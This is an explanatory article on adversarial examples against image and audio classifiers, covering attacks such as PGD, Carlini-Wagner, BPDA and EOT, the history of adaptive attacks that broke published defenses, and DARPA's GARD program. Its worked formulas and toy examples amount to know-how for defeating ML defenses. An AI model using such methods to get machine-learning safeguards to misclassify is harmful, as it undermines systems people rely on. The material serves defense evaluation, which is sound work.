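# DARPA's GARD program and how defenses against adversarial inputs are tested

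## What it means to test a defense against adversarial inputs

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defenses against them. Much of the field concerns adversarial examples, inputs altered on purpose so that a model gets them wrong. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the U.S. standards agency NIST, researchers showed in 2004 that adversarial examples existed for the simple statistical spam filters of the day. Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found they could change a neural network's answer by altering a picture in ways no person would notice, and that the same altered pictures often fooled other networks, even ones trained on different images.

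The standard illustration uses GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into categories. It receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colors, and computes a probability for each category. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph of a panda and changed every number by 0.007, some up and some down. That is about the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The photograph still looked like a panda to people, but GoogLeNet now labeled it a gibbon (reviewed in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

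Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes to an input matter because they add up. A unit in a network multiplies each input number by a weight and sums the products. If there are *n* inputs and the weights have average size *m*, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by ε*mn*. An image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers, so moving each by 0.007 can shift the sum by about 1,054 times the average weight size. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its pushes cancel out, so the attacker's advantage comes entirely from knowing which way to push each number.

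Researchers still disagree about the deeper cause. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines the set of all images that a standard network confidently labels "cat." By one measure, that set spreads over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions available to a small image, while real photographs of any one category spread over about 10. The paper argues that a small change to almost any picture can therefore make the network label it a cat.

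### How an attack finds an adversarial example

To search for an error, an attacker needs a measure of how wrong the model is. Training already supplies one: the loss, a number that is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The gradient of the loss shows, for each number in the image, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient once, in a single jump that they named the fast gradient sign method. The attack that became standard, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps and checks the direction again before each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it essentially like this:

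$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here *x* is the original image, *y* its correct label, θ the network's weights, *L* the loss, and *x*ᵗ the altered image after *t* steps of size α. The set *S* is the perturbation budget, which limits how much the image may change. Most budgets cap the change to any single number in the image, which researchers call an ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity") budget. The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves the image back to the nearest allowed one if a step takes it outside the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping each number that has changed too much.

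In a toy example, an image consists of three numbers, *a* = 100, *b* = 150 and *c* = 200, on a scale from 0 to 255. The model computes the score −*a* + 2*b* + *c* − 382 and answers "cat" if the score is above zero and "dog" if it is below. The image is of a cat, and its score is 18. The attacker has a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. The loss rises as the score falls, so the loss gradient is positive for *a* and negative for *b* and *c*. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget, here (107, 149, 203).

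| Stage | *a* | *b* | *c* | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 100 | 150 | 200 | 18 | cat |
| Random start | 107 | 149 | 203 | 12 | cat |
| Step 1, before projection | 109 | 147 | 201 | 4 | cat |
| Step 1, after projection | 108 | 147 | 201 | 5 | cat |
| Step 2, before projection | 110 | 145 | 199 | −3 | dog |
| Step 2, after projection | 108 | 145 | 199 | −1 | dog |

Both steps push *a* past its limit of 108, and projection brings it back each time. This slightly reduces the attacker's gain, but the attack still succeeds. In this toy example the gradient's signs are the same everywhere, so one big step would have worked as well. In a real network the gradient changes from place to place, which is why smaller steps help.

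Real attacks use similar settings. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 out of 255 and a step size of 2, with 7 steps in training and up to 20 in testing.

### What the attacker may do and know

The claim that a model is "robust" can't be tested unless the defender states a threat model, meaning what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide by researchers at Google Brain, MIT and Tübingen, treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one no experiment could prove the defender wrong. An attacker also has to stay within the threat model to break the defense. If a defender promises robustness to pixel changes of at most 8, an attacker who changes pixels by 20 may have learned something useful but has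 not broken the defense.

The attacker's goal may be any error or one specific error. Makers of a malware detector, for example, may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. The attacker's capability is usually defined by a perturbation budget, and a fixed budget assumes that changes within it don't alter the input's true category. This is usually but not always true. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best model within the standard budget of 8. From this small study, they estimated that the original label no longer fit roughly a tenth of attacked images, so a model with a perfect score on this test would outperform people.

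A bigger worry is that real attackers may not behave as these tests assume. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the system had marked uncertain. Attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using gradients. Carlini and colleagues concede that limiting attackers to small changes matches real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too. That seems right, but a military or commercial user learns rather little about a model's resistance to real attacks from its passing the small-change test.

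Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, its weights and any defense around it. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, or has to build adversarial examples against a similar model and try them on the target, which is called a transfer attack. Mądry and colleagues tested a defended CIFAR-10 network against both white-box and transfer attacks. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and its accuracy fell to 50.0% against seven steps of PGD with full access. Accuracy was 64.2% when the attack images came from a separately trained copy of the network and 86.0% when they came from a copy without the defense. A defender who ran only the last test would greatly overestimate the network's robustness.

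Carlini and colleagues tell defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, a rule cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. A defender may still keep a small secret, such as new random numbers for each input, but may not treat the method as secret.

Evasion attacks, such as PGD, alter the input to a model in use, while poisoning attacks corrupt the training data beforehand. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of attackers who write spam full of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on those messages starts rejecting legitimate mail as well. Testing a model with PGD does not show whether someone has tampered with its training data.

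### What a failed attack proves

The usual measure of a defense against evasion is robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues define it as the fraction of test images for which no change within the budget makes the model give a wrong label. One standard network in their experiments classifies 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%.

A model is robust on an image if no allowed change to the image makes the model mislabel it. Even a tiny image has far too many possible changes to try them all, so testers run attacks and count the images that the model still labels correctly. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, because the tester can show the altered image and the wrong label. A failed attack shows only that this attack, with these settings, found no such change. A better attack may succeed on more images, but it cannot undo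 earlier successes. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, which may be equal to it or anywhere below it.

Mądry and colleagues lowered the upper bound on a CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy by attacking it with more steps. The same network scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Testing with only the one-step attack would have overstated its robust accuracy by more than ten points.

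Sometimes a reported figure cannot be true. Uri Shaham, Yutaro Yamada and Sahand Negahban reported 70% accuracy against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker allowed to change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform gray, which would fool any classifier. The reported accuracy was high because the one-step attack was weak. Carlini and colleagues turn this reasoning into routine checks. Allowing larger pixel changes should always help the attacker, and accuracy should drop to guessing when the allowed changes are very large. Doubling the number of steps should change nothing once the attack has converged. Attacks that use gradients should beat attacks that don't. If they lose, the likely reason is gradient masking, in which a defense hides the gradients that attacks follow without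 removing the classifier's errors. The remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed against that particular defense.

Mądry and colleagues thought PGD was strong enough that a failed attack was evidence of a network's robustness. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist. This is decent evidence for the networks they examined, but it does not carry over to a new defense that distorts the gradient, which is the case a tester most needs to worry about.

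Random testing is not enough either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but a competent attacker searches for one deliberately.

### Defenses with and without proof

A certified defense works from the other side. It comes with a mathematical proof that no change within a stated budget can alter the model's answer on a given image, so the share of images that are both certified and correctly labeled is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a method that works with any classifier. They run it on many copies of an image, each with fresh random noise, and return the most common answer. A small shift in the image barely changes the cloud of noisy copies, so a label that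 wins by a wide margin cannot lose to a small shift. If the winning label has probability of at least *p*, above one half, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the answer is safe against any change of length less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. Length here means the square root of the summed squared changes, the ℓ2 norm. With σ = 0.5, a label that wins 90% of the time is safe to a radius of 0.64, and one that wins 99% of the time to 1.16. Because testers estimate *p* by sampling, the guarantee holds with a very high probability that they choose, not with certainty.

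On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at a radius of 0.5, which means that no future attack within that radius will push accuracy on the test below 49%. The same classifier got 67% of clean images right, so its true robust accuracy on the test must lie between those two figures. The certified radius is small, though, compared with the changes researchers commonly test on ImageNet. Changing every number in a 224-pixel-square image by 4 out of 255, a common test budget, makes a change of length about 6.1, which is twelve times that radius. Carlini and colleagues add that such proofs cover only the particular images tested, and that the best unproven defenses often appear far more robust.

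Among defenses without a mathematical guarantee of robustness, adversarial training has held up best under testing. The trainer repeatedly attacks the training images, usually with PGD, and adjusts the network's weights so that it labels the altered images correctly. Mądry and colleagues described this as a contest in which training looks for the weights that minimize the loss after the attacker has maximized it. When the attack budget was large, networks trained only on one-step attacks learned to resist those but still collapsed under PGD. By 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the public leaderboard RobustBench classified 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that the usual ten-step attack makes each round of training take nine times as much computation. Bunzel also finds that robust CIFAR-10 models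 under the same attack budget are on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or similar design.

### The GARD program

Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) was a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, that paid for defenses against such attacks and for shared ways to test them. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) announced the program on February 6, 2019, and said that existing defenses stopped only the attacks their designers had in mind. In April 2020, Intel (2020) announced that it and Georgia Tech would lead one of the teams for four years, and in December 2021, DARPA (2021) released the program's testbed, datasets and tools to the public. The program was due to wind down in fiscal 2024, and the Pentagon requested no money for it for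 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Academic work on testing defenses was under way before GARD began. PGD was already the standard attack, and Carlini and colleagues dated their guide to evaluation February 18, 2019, twelve days after DARPA's announcement. It is therefore unclear whether GARD changed how people test claims of robustness or mostly paid for work in a field that academics had already defined. DARPA has left much of the program's internal record unpublished, so part of any answer has to be inference.

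## Academic attacks that broke published defenses, 2017 to 2020

By the time DARPA announced GARD in February 2019, academic researchers had spent two years breaking one another's defenses and writing down how to test new ones. Their main rule was that a defense has to survive attacks built specifically for it, because surviving existing attacks proves little. Researchers developed this rule in five publications between May 2017 and February 2020, all written or co-written by Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher first at Berkeley and then at Google.

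### Ten detectors, 2017

By 2017 many researchers had tried to make networks label adversarial examples correctly, and most of their defenses had failed. Several groups turned to detecting and rejecting adversarial examples instead, which looked easier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked all ten detection methods proposed in the first seven papers on this approach. They first attacked as if unaware that a detector existed, and then with full knowledge of it.

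PGD looks for the most damaging change within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label of the attacker's choosing, *t*, by minimizing

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Here *x* is the original image, *x′* the altered one, and *Z* the raw scores that the network gives each category before it converts them into probabilities. The second term falls as the target category's score rises relative to the highest other score, and it stops falling once the target leads by κ. The constant *c*, which the attack finds by repeated search, sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed. Because an attack like this nearly always succeeds eventually, a detector is best judged by how much larger it forces the change to be.

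Carlini and Wagner attacked a classifier and its detector together by merging them into one function with an extra category, "adversarial," which scores highest exactly when the detector flags the input. An input that receives any other wrong label therefore gets past both.

Kathrin Grosse and colleagues had trained a network to put attacked images into a category of their own. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks made without knowledge of the defense. Attacks made with that knowledge succeeded every time, and the average size of the change they needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues had built a detector that watched a network's inner layers, and it caught 99% of weak attacks on CIFAR-10. It caught 81% of Carlini and Wagner's standard attacks but also flagged 28% of ordinary images, and it failed completely against attackers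 who knew about it.

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel built a detector on a statistical difference they had found between natural and attacked digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the borders of MNIST images, where pixels are almost always exactly zero in natural images and slightly above zero after an attack. The difference was an artifact of MNIST and disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such borders.

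The hardest detector to beat, by Reuben Feinman and colleagues, switched off random parts of the network and measured how much its answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the images. They then sampled several of these randomly thinned networks and looked for one change that fooled them all. This attack worked 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the change had to be about five times larger than before, but people still could not see it.

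Carlini and Wagner concluded that five of the ten methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. They recommended that anyone proposing a new defense show that an informed white-box attack fails against it, and noted that most of the papers they examined followed none of their recommendations.

### How a defense hides the gradient

Much of what went wrong in the following years was gradient masking, which the toy classifier from the previous section can illustrate. It computes the score *s* = −*a* + 2*b* + *c* − 382, answers "cat" when the score is above zero, and gives the original image (100, 150, 200) a score of 18. Suppose it also reports a probability,

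$$p(\text{cat}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-ks}}$$

which is the two-category version of softmax, the function that networks use to turn scores into probabilities. The constant *k* scales the score. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, −log *p*(cat), and for each point that the score falls, this loss rises by *k*(1 − *p*).

With *k* = 0.1, the probability of "cat" is 0.858 and the loss rises by 0.0142 per point. That slope is small but large enough for PGD to use, and it reaches "dog" in two steps, as before. If the defender multiplies the scores by 100, so that *k* = 10, the probability of "dog" becomes about 7 × 10⁻⁷⁹. Standard 32-bit arithmetic cannot hold a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. The gradient is then zero for every pixel, PGD has no direction to move in, and a tester records that the attack failed.

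The scaling has not changed any of the model's answers, because multiplying a score by 100 never changes its sign. The altered image (108, 145, 199) from the earlier example still scores −1, so the model still classifies it as a dog, now with 99.995% confidence. An attacker can avoid the problem by ignoring the probabilities and following the score itself, as Carlini and Wagner's formula does.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found a defense whose network gave a top score near 0 and other scores near −200. These scores reminded them of defensive distillation, a 2016 defense by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues that Carlini and Wagner had broken by dividing the scores by a large constant.

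In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows from a defense's design, and sorted it into three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defense contains a step such as rounding or its arithmetic is unstable. Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the defense uses randomness. Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defense feeds a network's output back in many times, so that the gradient shrinks toward zero or grows extremely large. Textbooks such as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) still use the same list.

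The remedy for a shattered gradient is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). A computer finds a gradient in two passes: a forward pass that computes the network's answer, and a backward pass that works out how each earlier number affected it. Suppose the defense first cleans the image with a function *g* that has no useful gradient, and then classifies the result with *f*. If *g* changes images only slightly, the attacker can run the real *g* on the forward pass and pretend on the backward pass that it did nothing:

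$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(x)}$$

Suppose the toy classifier rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 5 before scoring the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the true gradient is zero and PGD never changes the image. An attacker using BPDA ignores the rounding on the backward pass and takes steps of 2 in the usual directions. After one step the image is (102, 148, 198), which rounds back to the original. After two steps it is (104, 146, 196), which rounds to (105, 145, 195) and scores −2, so the classifier labels it a dog.

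Each approximate gradient is slightly inaccurate, so the attack may need more steps. Athalye and colleagues warned against using the approximation on the forward pass because it made the attack far weaker or useless.

For randomness the remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EOT). A single run gives a gradient that is right only for that run's random numbers. The attacker therefore averages over many runs:

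$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}[f(x;r)] \approx \frac{\nabla_x f(x;r_1)+\dots+\nabla_x f(x;r_n)}{n}$$

Here *f*(*x*; *r*) is the model's output on image *x* when the defense draws the random numbers *r*, 𝔼 is the average over all possible draws, and *n* is the number of runs. The average points toward changes that fool the model whatever numbers the defense draws next. Carlini and Wagner had already used this idea in their attack on the randomly thinned networks.

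### Nine defenses from one conference, 2018

Athalye and colleagues tried these remedies on defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main venues. They attacked all nine that were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks but had no mathematical proof of it, keeping to each defense's stated threat model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and of those, six failed completely and one failed in part.

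Cihang Xie and colleagues defended against adversarial inputs by randomly resizing each ImageNet photograph and adding a random border, which allowed 12,528 combinations. They reported 32.8% accuracy against an attack that covered a small, fixed set of combinations, and called attacking many more "computationally impossible." Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EOT) to draw new combinations at every step of their attack, and accuracy fell to zero.

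Chuan Guo and colleagues cleaned up images by methods such as compressing them or rebuilding them from patches of other pictures. The best versions had accuracy above 60%, which BPDA and EOT together reduced to zero. PixelDefend, by Yang Song and colleagues, altered each image to make it more probable according to a second network. Song's team reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and dismissed an attack on the whole system as too hard to compute, but BPDA cut accuracy to 9%.

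Guneet Dhillon and colleagues proposed a defense that randomly dropped units inside the network, but they tested it only with a one-step attack. An attack that averaged ten gradients per step reduced the network's accuracy to zero. Defense-GAN was only partly broken and kept 55% accuracy on MNIST.

Thermometer encoding, a defense by Jacob Buckman and colleagues, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. They reported 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and 80% when they combined it with adversarial training. An attack using BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone gave about 50%, so adding thermometer encoding had made the network worse. Buckman and colleagues had trained the network against an attack too weak to find its real errors.

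Their own results had shown a sign of gradient masking, because an attack with less access to the combined defense did more damage. Images made to fool a different network cut the defense's accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full access to the defense cut it only to 80%.

Athalye and colleagues could not meaningfully lower the accuracy of the remaining two defenses, both forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy under attack. A related method, tested with a perturbation budget half as large, kept 15%, compared with a claimed 16%.

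### Written rules, 2018 and 2019

In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2018) gave advice based on this experience. The web post, first dated May 26, 2018, grew out of a talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where the study of the ICLR defenses won a best paper award. Its first instruction was to attack the specific defense, and Carlini called any evaluation that skips this step "fundamentally flawed."

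Carlini compared a defense that stops only existing attacks to a weak cipher. If someone encrypts messages by shifting every letter 13 places, anyone can shift the letters back. Changing the shift to 14 defeats that exact attack but adds no security. Carlini also argued that another defense that stopped existing attacks was no advance, because more than 200 papers had already proposed defenses and well over half of those defenses did the same. Many authors made the problem worse by comparing a new defense's score against old attacks with an older defense's score against attacks tailored to it.

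In February 2019 the joint guide by Carlini and colleagues replaced the post. Its nine authors included two researchers whose own defenses had failed: Ian Goodfellow, who had co-written thermometer encoding, and Papernot, who had led the work on defensive distillation. Mądry, whose adversarial training had survived, was also an author. This agreement between attackers and defenders on how to test is decent evidence that the rule was more than one group's preference.

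The guide also tells testers how to find out why an attack fails. If a defense uses randomness, they should fix the random numbers, confirm that the attack works, and then gradually restore the randomness. They should also remove the defense and attack what remains. They should try any new attack on a defense that others have already broken, because an attack that fails there is probably faulty. They should count an image as robust only if it survives every attack, instead of averaging the results of each attack separately. If a later attack has cut an older defense's accuracy from 99% to 80%, new papers should compare their results with 80%.

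Carlini and colleagues warned against using their checklist to decide whether a defense worked, because they thought a worthless defense could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defenses, including Mądry's, did not. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) ranked the procedure among the most effective available but objected that it relied mainly on human experience, which left doubt about whether its results measured true robustness. The objection is fair, and the next study strengthened it.

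### Thirteen defenses, 2020

In a 2020 study, Tramèr and colleagues called adaptive attacks the "de facto standard" for testing defenses. They estimated that the share of new defenses tested this way had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen defenses from the field's three big conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and broke all of them.

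"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" reports in its case notes that four of the thirteen defense papers it examined contained no adaptive attack. The share that did was therefore about two thirds in this sample, lower than "nearly all". The other nine papers are the better test of the rule that defenses should be evaluated with adaptive attacks, because their researchers had tried to follow it.

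Results for seven of the thirteen defenses, all on CIFAR-10, compare easily. One appears twice because its authors proposed two versions.

| Defense | Accuracy under earlier attacks | Accuracy under Tramèr and colleagues' attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the largest values in each layer, plus adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Train several networks to make different mistakes (smaller budget) | 48.4% | 0% |
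| Combine yes-or-no networks through an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% |
| Replace the usual training loss | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Delete random pixels and reconstruct them | 35% | 15% |
| Average over blends with other images, plus adversarial training | 57% | 43.9% |
| Check a classifier's answers with robust detectors | 30% | 11% |
| Use the robust detectors as the classifier | 55% | 37% |

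The other six defenses were tested with different measures. Two detectors of adversarial examples caught none of them, though one had a published detection rate of 71.4%. A classifier built on image-generating networks fell to 1% accuracy. A group of low-precision networks fell to 1.5% when attackers could make changes only a third as large as those in the original test, which had given 13.5%. One defense was designed to stop attackers who alter only a few pixels, but a typical attack on it needed to alter 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network. A detector for speech recognition forced attackers to make slightly larger changes to the recording, a median of 46 instead of 41 on a scale of 65,536.

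The adaptive attacks in the original papers mostly failed for mundane reasons. The defense that trained several networks to differ had been tested against many attacks, but most were closely related and stopped after ten steps. Tripling the step size of one attack cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running it for 250 steps cut accuracy to 10%, and repeating it three times cut accuracy to 7%. A different kind of attack eliminated the remaining accuracy.

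The original evaluation of the defense that deletes random pixels used BPDA but did not average over the random deletions. Averaging over them with EOT reduced accuracy from 35% to 15%. With adversarial training added to the defense, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that adversarial training gives alone. Thermometer encoding had the same problem two years earlier.

Some defenses were tested with attacks that had the wrong goal. One defense gave a classifier a separate detector for each category and rejected an image only if the predicted category's detector flagged it. The attack in the original evaluation tried to fool every detector at once, which wasted perturbation on detectors that did not affect the decision. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong category at a time, fooling the classifier and only that category's detector, and kept the best result.

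Another failure occurred because Shengyuan Hu and colleagues wrote their own version of PGD and left out the step that reduces the gradient to its sign. The size of each change to the input therefore depended on the size of the gradient, which can be 0.00001 or less when a network is confident, so the attack barely changed the input. It succeeded 8.5% of the time, while the same code succeeded 32% of the time when it followed the network's raw scores. Tramèr and colleagues noticed the gap because the two methods normally differ by a few points at most.

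Tramèr and colleagues argued from these cases that nobody can automate an adaptive attack, because for any fixed attack someone can build a weak defense that stops it. AutoAttack, an automated suite of attacks, only partly broke two defenses that Tramèr's team had broken completely.

The thirteen failures do not give a failure rate for the whole field, because Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that illustrated different ideas. They did choose them before attacking any, and they reported every one. Not every defense was worthless, since a network trained on the reconstructed images kept about 10% accuracy even without its defensive first step. The teams behind twelve of the thirteen defenses confirmed the results. The evidence is strong that readers learn little from the statement "we tested against adaptive attacks" unless the attacker was skilled and had a reason to succeed.

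### Dates and funding beside GARD's

DARPA (2019) scheduled a meeting with prospective applicants for the day it announced GARD. Its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), is dated February 12, and DARPA planned for work to start that December.

| Date | Event | Funding that the authors acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Carlini and Wagner break ten detectors | Air Force Office of Scientific Research, Intel, Hewlett Foundation, Qualcomm |
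| February 2018 | Athalye and colleagues test nine ICLR defenses | National Science Foundation, Qualcomm, Hewlett Foundation |
| May 2018 | Carlini posts recommendations | None named |
| February 6, 2019 | DARPA announces GARD | |
| February 12, 2019 | DARPA issues the call for proposals | |
| February 18, 2019 | Carlini and colleagues date their guide | None named |
| December 2019 | Planned start of GARD | |
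| February 2020 | Tramèr and colleagues break thirteen defenses | DARPA, the intelligence agency IARPA, the U.S. and Swiss national science foundations, Germany's research ministry, Google, Open Philanthropy |

GARD was not the source of the adaptive-attack rule, because Carlini and Wagner had published its substance 21 months before the call and Carlini had argued for it at length in his post. In 2019 DARPA complained that existing defenses stop only the attacks their designers had in mind. Carlini had written something similar the year before, though there is no evidence that DARPA took the idea from him. GARD also can't explain the spread of adaptive testing by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues' paper appeared two months after GARD's planned start and two months before Intel announced its team, and it covered defenses that other researchers had already finished.

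The Pentagon did help fund this work, however. The Air Force supported the 2017 study, and the 2020 paper's acknowledgments list DARPA contract HR001120C0015 under Mądry's support. The "20" marks a contract from fiscal 2020, when GARD was due to start, so it may well be a GARD contract, but the acknowledgments don't name a program.

In 2019, academia lacked people to apply the rule. Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper that re-tested earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. Re-testing was slow and brought little reward. Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defenses as attacking them. A government program could pay for that labor and require the teams it funded to hand over working code.

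## The 2019 call for proposals and its measures of success

In its call for proposals, HR001119S0026, DARPA required every team it funded to hand over source code and sample data. It wanted one team to build a testbed that other organizations could use, and to maintain a library of published attacks and of the defenses that GARD produced. It expected to let the teams publish their findings freely. The numerical goals it set for the defenses rose in three stages over four years.

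### What DARPA thought was wrong

DARPA's account of the field matched what had happened in 2017 and 2018. Researchers kept proposing defenses, others kept getting past them, and many people had begun to suspect that defending was much harder than attacking. DARPA praised one defense, adversarial training, because it works against any attack that stays within the budget. But it is slow, and it protects only against changes measured in one particular way. A network trained to ignore tiny changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker changes a few pixels a lot.

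DARPA blamed much of the trouble on a lack of theory. It also thought that testers often relied on "simplistic measures that are less relevant to security," which it did not name. It proposed testing defenses in evaluation scenarios, each with its own threat model and limits on both attacker and defender. In a guide published six days later, Carlini and colleagues also asked defenders to state their threat model.

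DARPA wanted its threat models to cover much more than the usual academic test, which made tiny changes to image files. It listed stickers on street signs, poisoned training data, sound and video, and several attacks at once. It also wanted testers to account for computing requirements, because published attacks often assumed that the attacker had unlimited resources.

DARPA was wrong to write that researchers had rarely considered "blind" attacks, its name for transfer attacks. Szegedy and colleagues had studied them in 2013, and Mądry and colleagues in 2017.

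### Who would build and who would test

GARD aimed to develop a theory of what makes a machine-learning system defensible, create defenses that work against broad classes of attack, and design tests that would show which defense works best in a given situation with given resources.

DARPA divided the work into two technical areas. Teams in the first would develop theory and defenses, and a team in the second would build the testbed. An organization that won a contract in the first area could not hold any part of the second. DARPA said this was to avoid conflicts of interest and keep the test results objective. In academic research, the people who proposed a defense usually tested it too, and Tramèr and colleagues later showed that such tests could be badly flawed even when the researchers tried to follow the rules for testing.

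A third party, the Government Evaluator, would devise the scenarios and run the tests. DARPA did not recruit for this role through the call. The evaluator may have been MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the U.S. government. DARPA did not give MITRE that title, but it later described the testbed as using datasets and scenarios that MITRE had made.

DARPA invited the defense teams to join the discussion of scenarios and promised them ample notice before each evaluation. The government would also fix the list of attacks in advance. The testing was independent, but the attacks were not held out, because the teams could know which ones to expect.

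The schedule ran for 48 months from a planned start in December 2019. Phase 1 lasted 12 months and covered systems with a single sensor, such as one camera. Phase 2 lasted 18 months and added systems with several sensors of the same kind. Phase 3 also lasted 18 months. It added systems that combine different kinds of sensors, such as sound with video, and defenses that adapt or gather more data under attack. Every defense team had to work on still images, with datasets at least as large as ImageNet, and on audio, video or both. Reviews took place twice a year, and at least one scenario in each phase had to involve the physical world.

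DARPA planned for attackers to get stronger as the program went on, listing black-box attacks among the new difficulties of Phase 2 and white-box attacks among those of Phase 3. In academic work, by contrast, a defender assumes from the start that the attacker knows everything. DARPA also said in the call that scenarios would cover a range of attacker knowledge, so white-box tests could have come earlier. But a team that planned by the schedule could have spent 30 months on a defense before facing an attacker with full access.

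GARD was also basic research. DARPA ruled out work on military datasets and said that its scenarios would not imitate any particular military system.

### The people and the teams

Hava Siegelmann launched GARD as its program manager. In DARPA's announcement, she compared the defenses she wanted to the immune system, which remembers an attack and responds better to the next one. Bruce Draper, a computer scientist from Colorado State University, ran the program once work began. In *How to secure AI systems*, a 2023 Open Source Initiative podcast, he said he stepped in shortly before the start because the manager who had just set up the project had to leave DARPA unexpectedly.

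The full list of teams is less clear. Draper mentioned 13 performers in an interview with Federal News Network about two years into the program, and about 15 partners in the podcast. DARPA's *GARD*, the program's web page, names Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research as the five organizations that produced its shared tools. Jason Martin at Intel and Polo Chau at Georgia Tech led their institutions' work on a joint team. Georgia Tech's share was $1.3 million.

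Biometric Update's *Intel takes the lead on DARPA effort to end machine-learning spoofing* (2020) repeated a report by the technology publication Protocol that four more organizations would take part: SRI International, Johns Hopkins University, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. Biometric Update also called Intel the prime contractor for all of GARD, although Intel had claimed that role only within its own team, so the list may also contain errors.

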